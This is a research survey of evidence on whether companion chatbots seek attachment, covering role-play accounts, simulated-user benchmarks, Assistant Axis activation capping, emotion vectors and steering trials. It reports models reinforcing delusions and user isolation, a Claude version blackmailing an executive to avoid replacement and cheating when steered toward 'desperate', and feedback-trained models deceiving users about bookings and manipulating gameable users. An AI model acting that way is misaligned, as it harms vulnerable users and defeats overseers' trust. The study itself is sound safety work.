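Role-play can explain almost any reply after the fact, because fiction contains so many kinds of lover. To test this explanation, researchers have to say in advance what it rules out. For example, if a chatbot kept expressing affection in new chats about spreadsheets, with memory off, that would be hard to explain as role-play, because nothing in the transcript would suggest that it should play a lover.

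A stronger test would prompt a model to play different characters, such as a tutor who likes to finish on time, a gruff mechanic and a grandmother who tells everyone to ring their friends. If janus is right that a model will play any character equally readily, the tutor should end the lesson and the grandmother should tell the user to ring a friend. If every character gave the user a reason to stay, the pressure to stay would have to come from something other than the characters.

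Marks and colleagues describe one way this could happen without a hidden schemer. Training a model to maximise engagement might produce a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that searches for whichever persona engages the user. No persona would need the goal of keeping the user, but the system as a whole would still tend to do so. A single conversation would look like ordinary role-play, because each line would be in character. Over many conversations, a router should be detectable because it would change persona when the user loses interest, even where the story gives no reason to.

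They also report evidence that a post-trained model is not a neutral simulator, because the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes as someone else. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, the kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant a harmful request. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave each about 50 per cent.

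The same method would work for attachment. Researchers could have a model write the user's next message after a goodbye. If the post-trained model had the user decide to stay much more often than the original model did, that would suggest a preference that extends beyond the character's own lines.

### What "only role-play" leaves open

Even if Google is right that the Gavalas conversations were role play, that doesn't reduce their effect on the user. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tricks someone into sending real money to a real bank account, and say it would be "little consolation" to the victim that the chatbot was only playing a role. Likewise, a user who leaves a partner on a chatbot character's advice has still ended a real relationship.

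A role-played character can also pursue goals, if the model is capable enough to plan for it. A well-played jealous lover might try flattery, then guilt, then lies about a rival, all to keep the user. The character would be goal-directed even if the model had no such goal and would have played someone happy to be alone just as well.

The difference matters most for how long the goal lasts. A character's goal should end when the scene does, whereas a goal in the model would carry over into other scenes and characters. But a companion app restores the scene every day from a character description and stored memories, so a character's goal could last as long as the user keeps subscribing. Post-training may not remove such a goal. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

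### *Lost in Delusion*

With simulated users, researchers can change the story while keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users in distress. They based 30 user personas on features of 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Each persona had one of three themes: emotional dependence on an AI, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, or a spiritual mission.

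A language model played the user for 16 turns, and the user's distress rose through four levels: none, mild distress that the user was coping with, moderate distress that disturbed sleep or concentration, and thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each persona had two versions, which opened with the same ordinary turns. In one the user was only distressed, and in the other the user also held a delusional belief that became more prominent as the distress grew. In an emotional-dependence script, this belief concerned the user's bond with the AI.

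The team tested six chatbots and had another language model score every reply. When the simulated user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) in 53 to 61 per cent. When the user was only distressed, no model scored above 6 per cent.

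Delusions also made the smaller models less likely to direct the user to sources of help. In the last four turns, when the risk was greatest, OLMo did so at least once in 66 per cent of the conversations without a delusion and 22 per cent of those with one. For Qwen the figures were 37 and 11 per cent. The models still detected the distress. When the researchers had them rate it before replying, they chose "moderate" in at least 88 per cent of these turns, with or without the delusion.

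Role-play would produce this gap between recognising distress and acting on it. A model can label the user's state correctly when asked and still write the reply that fits the story. The effect of earlier replies also fits this explanation. In the delusional version, the longer a model had gone along with the user's premises, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the other version, going along with the user was associated with slightly more suggestions of help (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to step in later. The correlations could also arise if some models were more agreeable than others.

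Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 pointed to help earlier when the user was delusional than when the user was only distressed. When distress followed the same schedule in both kinds of conversation, Claude Haiku pointed to help at the first sign of mild distress in 67 per cent of the delusional conversations. Evidently a delusional story can prompt a model to be cautious instead of playing along. The study can't show which part of these models' training caused this.

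The team also tried changing the weaker models' instructions. Telling a model to assess the user's distress first made it less likely to enable harm, but not when the user was delusional. Telling it to check for delusions and then draft advice on how to respond made it confirm delusions less often. This depended on the model noticing the delusion, and OLMo missed 80 per cent of the delusional turns.

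The study is indirect evidence about relationship-seeking behaviour because it scored whether chatbots agreed with delusions and suggested help, and did not count declarations of love or pleas to stay. Spiritual delusions led to the most reinforcement of harm, ahead of themes such as emotional dependence.

### Benchmarks of companionship and boundaries

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark (a standard test that can be run on many models) for companionship. They used 53 detailed Reddit posts to identify ways in which users treat a chatbot as a companion, such as naming it, declaring love or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these behaviours. The chatbot being tested answers each message with no earlier conversation, so INTIMA measures how a model starts out and how it reacts to a single cue, but not how a role builds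 up.

A fourth language model labelled the replies. Four labels cover reinforcing companionship: agreeing too readily, sounding human, prolonging the conversation and presenting the AI as better than people. Four others cover setting boundaries, such as declining to be treated as a person or suggesting human company. All four systems tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma replied that hearing this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude said it was glad to help and gently encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.

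The overall result makes the behaviour look more common than it is, because follow-up questions and offers such as "I'm here anytime" count as reinforcing companionship. Of the four reinforcing traits, presenting the AI as better than people comes closest to interfering in someone's relationships, and it was the rarest.

The models also differed in when they set boundaries. Claude was the most likely to decline to be treated as a person when users talked about love and intimacy. But when users disclosed loneliness, grief or anxiety, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. A model that passes a test about romance could therefore still set too few boundaries with a lonely user.

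Kwok and colleagues used INTIMA's labels to compare eight models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, with people who had supported someone in recorded conversations. All eight models agreed more readily than the people did and did more to keep the conversation going. The differences were smaller for presenting oneself as better than other people, and some models scored slightly below the human supporters on this.

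For several behaviours, the models differed from people most consistently when the user moved on to lighter subjects. One human supporter reassured a student who was anxious about a test, then just asked for the score when the student brought up the result. Early in one conversation, GPT-4.1 called a user's tight budget for a loft a "smart move". After the user confided something painful, it answered a similar remark about money with "don't lose heart". A chatbot might keep returning to a user's feelings when the user is trying to get back to practical matters.

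In Singh and colleagues' tests, six of the eight models reinforced the bond significantly more than in the control conversations when the simulated user became more attached, more dependent and more inclined to treat the chatbot as a person at the same time. The size of the change is uncertain because the two judging models gave different results on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those, one judge's scores showed an increase and the other's showed a decrease.

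*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 systems on ten companionship skills over 20-turn conversations. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failing across all systems was warmth without real support. In one example, a woman about to get married says that marriage terrifies her. A reply that calls her "sweetheart" and promises that the couple will be happy makes the simulated user withdraw, because it dismisses her fear. The low ranking of role-play models suggests that being good at playing a character doesn't make a model good at understanding the user. It doesn't show that these models are clingy, since only one of the ten skills concerns boundaries and safety.

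### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Researchers use simulated users partly because they can rarely get real conversations. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that works from court documents and simulations for this reason. Simulations also let developers test a risky product without exposing anyone to it.

Some simulated users are more persistent than most people would be. Singh and colleagues told the model playing the user that this user had a deep psychological need to escalate and should continue even when the chatbot pushed back. A real user might stop at that point or lose interest. The results therefore show how a model responds to sustained pressure, not how often such conversations happen. The same version of Claude played the user and acted as one of the two judges, so anything it tends to miss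 could affect both the conversation and the score.

Checks on the realism of simulated users often establish less than they seem to. Two raters with clinical training read a sample of the user messages in *Lost in Delusion*. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and the presence of a delusion moderately well (0.57). This shows that the simulated user mostly followed its script, but not that a distressed person would write that way. Aquilina and colleagues describe the messages as stylised compared with real chats.

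Liu and colleagues came closer by training their simulated user on tens of thousands of real conversations, which made it much better at predicting what people write. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, fell from 40.6 to 17.4 on messages from real users that it had not seen. But only 2.28 per cent of the real turns showed someone opening up deeply in response to a good reply, so the team had to add invented examples of this.

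These tests are also short. They run for 12 to 20 turns at most, while one conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 5,067 messages. The simulated users don't have real spouses they could neglect, and they don't come back every night for six months.

If the role-play account is right, tests with simulated users have a further problem, because the simulated user is also a language model playing a character inferred from the transcript. When the chatbot writes a line from a love story, the simulated user may continue the story, whereas a real person might get bored, feel embarrassed or be interrupted. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a simulated user the first part of a real chat log and comparing its next messages with what the person actually wrote. If simulated users continued the romance where real people had changed the subject, tests of this kind would be overstating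 how far conversations escalate.

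## Measuring persona drift inside models

Several explanations usually fit what a chatbot wrote in a transcript. Researchers who can download a model can also record its activations, the numbers inside it. If the model has left the Assistant persona when it declares love, its activations should change too. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for such changes in three downloadable models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

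### From 275 roles to one axis

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu's team wanted to know where the Assistant lies in that space relative to other characters.

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, producing 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, because characters with different temperaments would answer it differently. Another language model judged whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all in each response. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at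 a middle layer over the responses in which the model played the role, and called the result a role vector. They also collected 1,200 responses in which the model answered the questions as itself.

The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. This standard method finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Applied to children's heights, weights and shoe sizes, it would probably find overall size first. The first component of the role vectors had characters such as the bard, ghost and leviathan toward one end and professional roles such as the evaluator, reviewer and consultant toward the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end.

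The axis itself is a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average of the default responses − average of the fully role-playing role vectors

To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the axis and add up the results. This total, called the projection, is high when the reply resembles the default Assistant and low when it resembles the average of the other roles.

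Steering experiments showed that the axis affects behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. When the team told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

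In Gemma, "romantic" is one of the five roles furthest from the Assistant, which is the most suggestive detail for relationship-seeking behaviour. The other four are bohemian, trickster, bard and prophet, so the word may mean a dreamer more than a lover. An appendix to the study also lists these five roles for Gemma before post-training and gives a different list, without "romantic", for the finished model, so one of the two tables is presumably mislabelled. A separate analysis of 240 traits is more reassuring, since "romantic" is also among the five traits least like Gemma's default Assistant, though it is not in the bottom five for Qwen or Llama.

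Moving away from the Assistant and becoming warmer are different changes. Llama's default persona resembles traits such as patience, generosity and supportiveness. In Qwen, warmth seems to lie mostly along the third component, which has the caregiver, counsellor and empath at one end, the hacker and robot at the other, and the Assistant in between. A chatbot could therefore become much more like a caregiver while moving little along the Assistant Axis.

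### Which conversations move a model

The team wrote five user backstories for each of four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and repeated the set with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The three models under test had no system prompt. All of them moved away from the Assistant persona in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Gemma also moved somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

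The simulated users may have been pushier than real ones. Their instructions described the purpose of the conversation as "evoking interesting persona behavior" and told them to keep pleasantries to a minimum and not to say goodbye.

The researchers then tested which user messages came before a low reading. In the messages that stood out, users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded to know what its experience is like, asked for a particular literary voice, or disclosed something painful. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical advice kept the model near the Assistant. Roose's questions about Bing's shadow self pressed it to reflect on its own nature, and his question about a rake was the kind of practical request that brings the Assistant back.

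One case study with Qwen followed the same course as the rake example. When a user told it to play a broker who helped insider traders, its position dropped at once. Ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back up. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

The user's latest message seems to matter most, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The message's meaning explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A therapy-like conversation might therefore produce a steady decline because the user's messages get steadily more personal. History probably matters too, since Kwok and colleagues found that something the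 user had confided still affected replies after four turns of small talk. A regression that included the previous reply's position would test this more directly.

A model's persona may also be less stable during coding than these short chats suggest. *ContextEcho* followed coding agents for up to 1,500 steps and compared 23 models from 10 organisations. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models presented their identity.

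Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant makes harmful replies more likely by combining each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions. After each opening they asked 440 harmful questions, for example about carrying out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant, while far from it their frequency depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon complied more often.

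### A distressed user

The requests in that experiment had nothing to do with attachment, but in a case study with Llama 3.3 70B, a simulated user in distress grew increasingly attached to the chatbot. Llama at first replied that its primary goal was to provide assistance, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". By the end, the user wanted to talk to nobody else and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed this instead of recognising a possible reference to suicide. Llama's position on the axis fell slowly over the conversation.

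In a summary of the paper, Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, wrote that Llama gradually "positioned itself as the user's romantic companion". The paper instead describes a claim to a special relationship, and none of the lines it quotes in discussing the case is romantic. Llama did take on a companion's role, but readers would need the full transcript to tell whether that role was romantic.

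Llama also supported the user's isolation, though in this account the user raised the idea. Qwen went further in a similar conversation with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It promised always to listen, and when the user said they would never talk to anyone else, it replied "I will be with you forever" and promised never to ask them to change that decision.

In both conversations the user proposed withdrawing and the model agreed. This is dangerous, but it does not show that the model had a relational goal. It would be more informative to see how the model replies to a user who wants to talk to family, for example by phoning a sister, as in the Raine case.

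The falling line on the graph is also weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because the researchers calculated each position from the reply's own activations, averaged over all its tokens. A reply written in a devoted companion's voice will score low because of how it is written. Showing that leaving the Assistant persona contributed to what the model wrote requires changing the activations and seeing whether the reply changes.

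### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a floor. If the activations for a token fall too far from the Assistant, the software moves them back to the floor, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The rule is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the floor.

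Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Let the axis be v = (0.6, 0.8) and the floor τ = 3. If a token's activations are h = (1, 0.5), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. This is 2 below the floor, so the minimum in the formula is −2, and the rule adds twice the axis to h:

(1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.1)

The new projection is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 3, which is the floor. A token with activations of (5, 2) has a projection of 4.6, above the floor, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The rule moves activations only along the axis, so whatever the model represents at right angles to it, perhaps including the topic of the conversation, stays the same at that layer.

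The team tried different floors and layers on Qwen and Llama. The best floor was the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of the model's responses, some given as itself and some in other roles. That floor was close to the Assistant's own average projection, so capping presumably also nudges many ordinary replies. Capping worked best at several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

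The researchers measured the effect on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, in this case by giving it a harmful character to play. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent (Anthropic's summary says "roughly 50%"). In earlier tests, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A 60 per cent reduction from those rates would still leave harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third of attempts.

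Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved scores slightly. The researchers chose the floor and layers that did best on these same tests and on the jailbreaks they used, so results on new tests and jailbreaks would probably be somewhat worse. The emotional intelligence test had only 171 problems, and a good score on it does not guarantee that a lonely user would find the capped model comforting.

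The team also replayed the distressing conversations with capping on. Llama still engaged with the user but gently suggested talking to other people as well, and it treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Qwen also remained supportive and pointed the user toward other people. These replays are the most direct evidence that leaving the Assistant persona contributes to this behaviour, because the user's messages were unchanged. But there were only two conversations. Many reruns would strengthen the evidence, as would a control that moved the activations equally far in a random direction.

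### The same axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen with 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Two of their own runs were about as similar to each other (0.969). The English axis therefore depends little on the particular roles or questions used.

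They then built an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate runs in Swahili produced much more similar axes (0.886), so noise does not explain Swahili's low similarity to English. Unreliable translation might explain part of it, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

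Qwen's default state was above the floor set for English only when the model was using English. In the other 30 languages, an alarm based on the axis and calibrated in English would go off as if the model had left the Assistant persona before any role-play began, and capping would alter the model's normal replies. The floor needs to be calibrated separately for each language, and presumably for any other setting in which a model's normal replies differ.

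### Vectors for traits and emotions

The Assistant Axis has a single reference point, the default persona. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, each measure one named trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), and then to show its opposite. A judge model discards responses that don't show the requested behavior. The persona vector is the average activation for the first set of responses minus the average for the second. Researchers can project a reply's activations onto the vector to measure the trait, or add the vector to the model's activations to strengthen it. A vector for relationship-seeking works the same way.

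Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, although humour developed much more slowly than malice. Vectors from early versions could still steer the finished assistant. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned. The study did not test possessiveness, but if the same is true of it, a model that never shows a jealous persona by default would still be able to adopt one.

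Such vectors measure some traits more accurately than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used them to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt. Their scores explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in behaviour for empathy, sociality and three other traits, but just over half for sycophancy and about a third for hallucination (making things up). A vector for possessiveness would need to be tested separately before anyone relied on it.

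In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model has newer successors but is much closer to current products than Gemma 2 is. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them.

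The activity of the "loving" vector is easy to misread. It rose just before Claude replied to all eight test messages, including complaints about a useless answer and a boring sales report, so it seems to accompany ordinary kindness. Strengthening the vector made Claude more sycophantic. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally gave a polite explanation of coincidence, but with the vector strengthened it called the ability "a profound gift". Weakening the vector reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher, which is a drawback of simply removing affection from a model.

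In another test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because the chatbot understood them better, and asked it not to object. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training. The representations of "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both versions, but post-training reduced the activity of "jealous" and increased that of "weary" and "gloomy". Before post-training, the model advised the user against isolation but also mentioned "our special connection". After post-training, it said plainly that it was concerned. Post-training seems to have reduced relationship-seeking behaviour in response to this one message.

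These vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the user, the Assistant and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a persistent emotional state belonging to one speaker and found nothing that held up on ordinary text, though the model may store such a state in a form their method cannot detect. High "jealous" activity during a love scene would therefore show that jealousy is relevant to the line the chatbot is writing, but not that the chatbot had been jealous since the user's last visit.

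Even a short-lived representation can change what a model does. In one test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI system that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and weakening it by the same amount reduced the rate to zero. In coding tests, strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text. The same representation could lead a companion chatbot to plead when a user says goodbye. Researchers could check by measuring "desperate" at that point and then weakening it to see whether the pleading stops.

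### What a reading leaves open

Steering experiments show that a direction can influence a model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes from it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction for giving in to a user's pressure eliminated only about a quarter of the behaviour, so most of it had other causes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that quite different directions can have similar effects. Vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98 per cent as much in Qwen.

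*Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that a reading can also shift without a change in persona, because any change in activations that points partly along an axis will shift the reading on it. The study therefore compares each shift with those produced by random directions equally similar to the axis, and counts only the excess. The same correction would make claims about persona drift more convincing.

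The most important limit of the Assistant Axis is that it measures only whether the model is writing as its default self. A low reading doesn't identify the character that has replaced the default or show whether that character wants anything, so a ghost, an angel and a possessive boyfriend could all produce the same number. A high reading doesn't guarantee safety either, because a chatbot can use an adviser's calm tone to discourage someone from confiding in their family. ChatGPT's alleged reply to Adam Raine about his brother might have registered as ordinary Assistant talk.

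The four explanations do lead one to expect different readings over the course of a conversation, but each pattern has more than one possible cause:

| Explanation | Expected position on the axis | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator design | Far from the Assistant from the first reply | A user's own request for a character |
| Persona instability | Near the Assistant at first, then further away as the talk gets personal; back again for practical questions | A story that develops gradually |
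| Role-play capture | Far away once the story starts, and again each time it resumes | A user who keeps returning to painful subjects |
| Goal-directedness | No particular position | Not applicable, since either the Assistant or another character could have the goal |

In a companion app, the operator may intend the model to be far from the Assistant. A model following Ani's instructions should start there, before anything has gone wrong. The conversation experiments in *The Assistant Axis* used no system prompt, so they do not show what is normal for a companion. An operator would first have to measure the character's usual range, then look for departures from it. Even then, an outburst of jealousy would fall within the normal range if the character is jealous by design.

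Capping might still be useful in such an app. With capping on, Qwen continued to play the insider-trading broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A companion character that responded similarly could stay affectionate without objecting to the user's friends. It might instead become impersonal, which would protect users but remove the companionship the operator is selling. Capping would not help if the default persona itself had learned to seek attachment.

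Showing that a model has a goal would require more evidence than its position on an axis or an active emotion. *The Pain Axis* (2026) notes that adding a "pain" direction may make a model play a character in pain without putting the model in pain. A model steered toward "loving" or "jealous" may also just be writing a lover's lines. Evidence of a goal would be an internal representation of an outcome, such as the user staying, that remained active across characters and topics. Suppressing it should then stop all the tactics that serve that outcome, including flattery, guilt and practical excuses to keep talking. If only the romantic lines stopped, that would suggest the representation was of romance rather than of the goal.

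## Whether training rewards attachment-seeking, and whether that makes it a goal

If a chatbot has a goal of keeping its users, it most likely learned it in training. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well, so it would favour relationship-seeking replies if people score them above plainer ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having thousands of people talk to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship.

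### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B with a vector trained on thousands of pairs of replies written by language models. Each pair had one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. The researchers trained the vector so that adding it to the model's activations favoured the relationship-seeking kind and subtracting it favoured the other. The relationship-seeking replies showed humour and personality, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience, gradually disclosed more about the AI and signalled investment in the user. These traits did not include jealousy or pleas to stay, so the trial covers the milder end of the behaviour.

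Each participant got one of five steering strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (no steering) to +1 (warmest). In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them at random to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered a survey.

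In the first session, people rated the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions. On average, people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

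Attachment did not fade along with enjoyment. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and it was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell over the same month, and it fell faster with the warm versions.

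The researchers interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it does in some addictions. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. That is a small effect. Feeling sad when a pleasant, paid routine ends is also far from dependence. In a behavioural test at the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones.

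Using a warm version for a month did not improve people's psychosocial health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average benefit or harm must be very small. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was not significant either. Chatbot memory mostly had no detectable effect, although it features in several accounts of the worst cases. Those cases involved far longer conversations, and some of the users were already in distress.

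### What ratings would teach a model

Developers usually train models on ratings or comparisons of replies from single conversations, when the warm versions still have their full 11-point lead. Collecting ratings after a month would weaken the incentive but not remove it, since the warm versions were still 4 points ahead then. Measuring whether people come back could be worse, because people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in AI companionship afterwards. Return visits might therefore keep rewarding warmth after the enjoyment had faded.

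Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Training on average ratings should therefore make a cold model friendlier only up to about that strength. This could produce a chatbot that is somewhat too friendly, but it would not explain one that tells a user to leave his wife. A system that could recognise the few users who respond well to more extreme behaviour might go further with them.

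Current models are already fairly close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10, and scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28. Training on short-term ratings would produce such a rise, but so would companies deliberately choosing friendlier personas. Another language model did the scoring, and it may give higher scores to the style of newer models.

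Training on chat logs could reward romantic messages even if they had no effect on how long people keep chatting. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, romantic messages tended to occur in longer conversations. A second model trained to predict whether the user will write again, like the one Chai used, would learn this association whatever its cause. It would give romantic drafts higher scores, and the chatbot would send more of them.

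### Two trials that found less

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, but loneliness could have caused the heavy use instead of resulting from it.

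This does not contradict the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, because Fang and colleagues changed the voice and the topic but not how strongly the model sought a relationship. The results differ more on the effect of topic, which both trials varied. In the steering trial, people who discussed personal matters scored about 9 points higher on reliance on the AI than those who discussed policy. That trial was twice as large as Fang's, and its other participants were arguing about politics, which may explain the difference.

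In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. They also tended to want social connection more, though they were not lonelier.

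A trial with roughly 90 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would have missed differences as small as those in the steering trial. The three trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary friendly chat does little to most people's relationships, but none was designed to measure the effect of a chatbot that belittles a user's partner or discourages contact with family.

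### Training on users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of training that would use such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to give approved replies more often and the others less often, then repeated the process with the updated model.

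Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users tempted by drugs or theft approved of replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to give encouragement. In another, users disliked hearing that the booking system had returned an error, so the model learned to tell them that their ticket had been booked.

In the experiment most relevant to attachment, only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to treat the other 98 per cent properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. Training could therefore reward replies that most users would dislike, even if it relies on average ratings, because the model can give those replies only to the few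 users who approve of them.

When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model mostly stopped lying about success. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This change happened between training runs, each of which strengthened whichever replies still earned approval. The model need not have considered lying, found it blocked and chosen another method, though the result looks that way.

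The users in these experiments were simulated, and the conversations that produced the main results lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable. They have therefore shown that user feedback can teach manipulation, but not that it teaches a model to build a bond over weeks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

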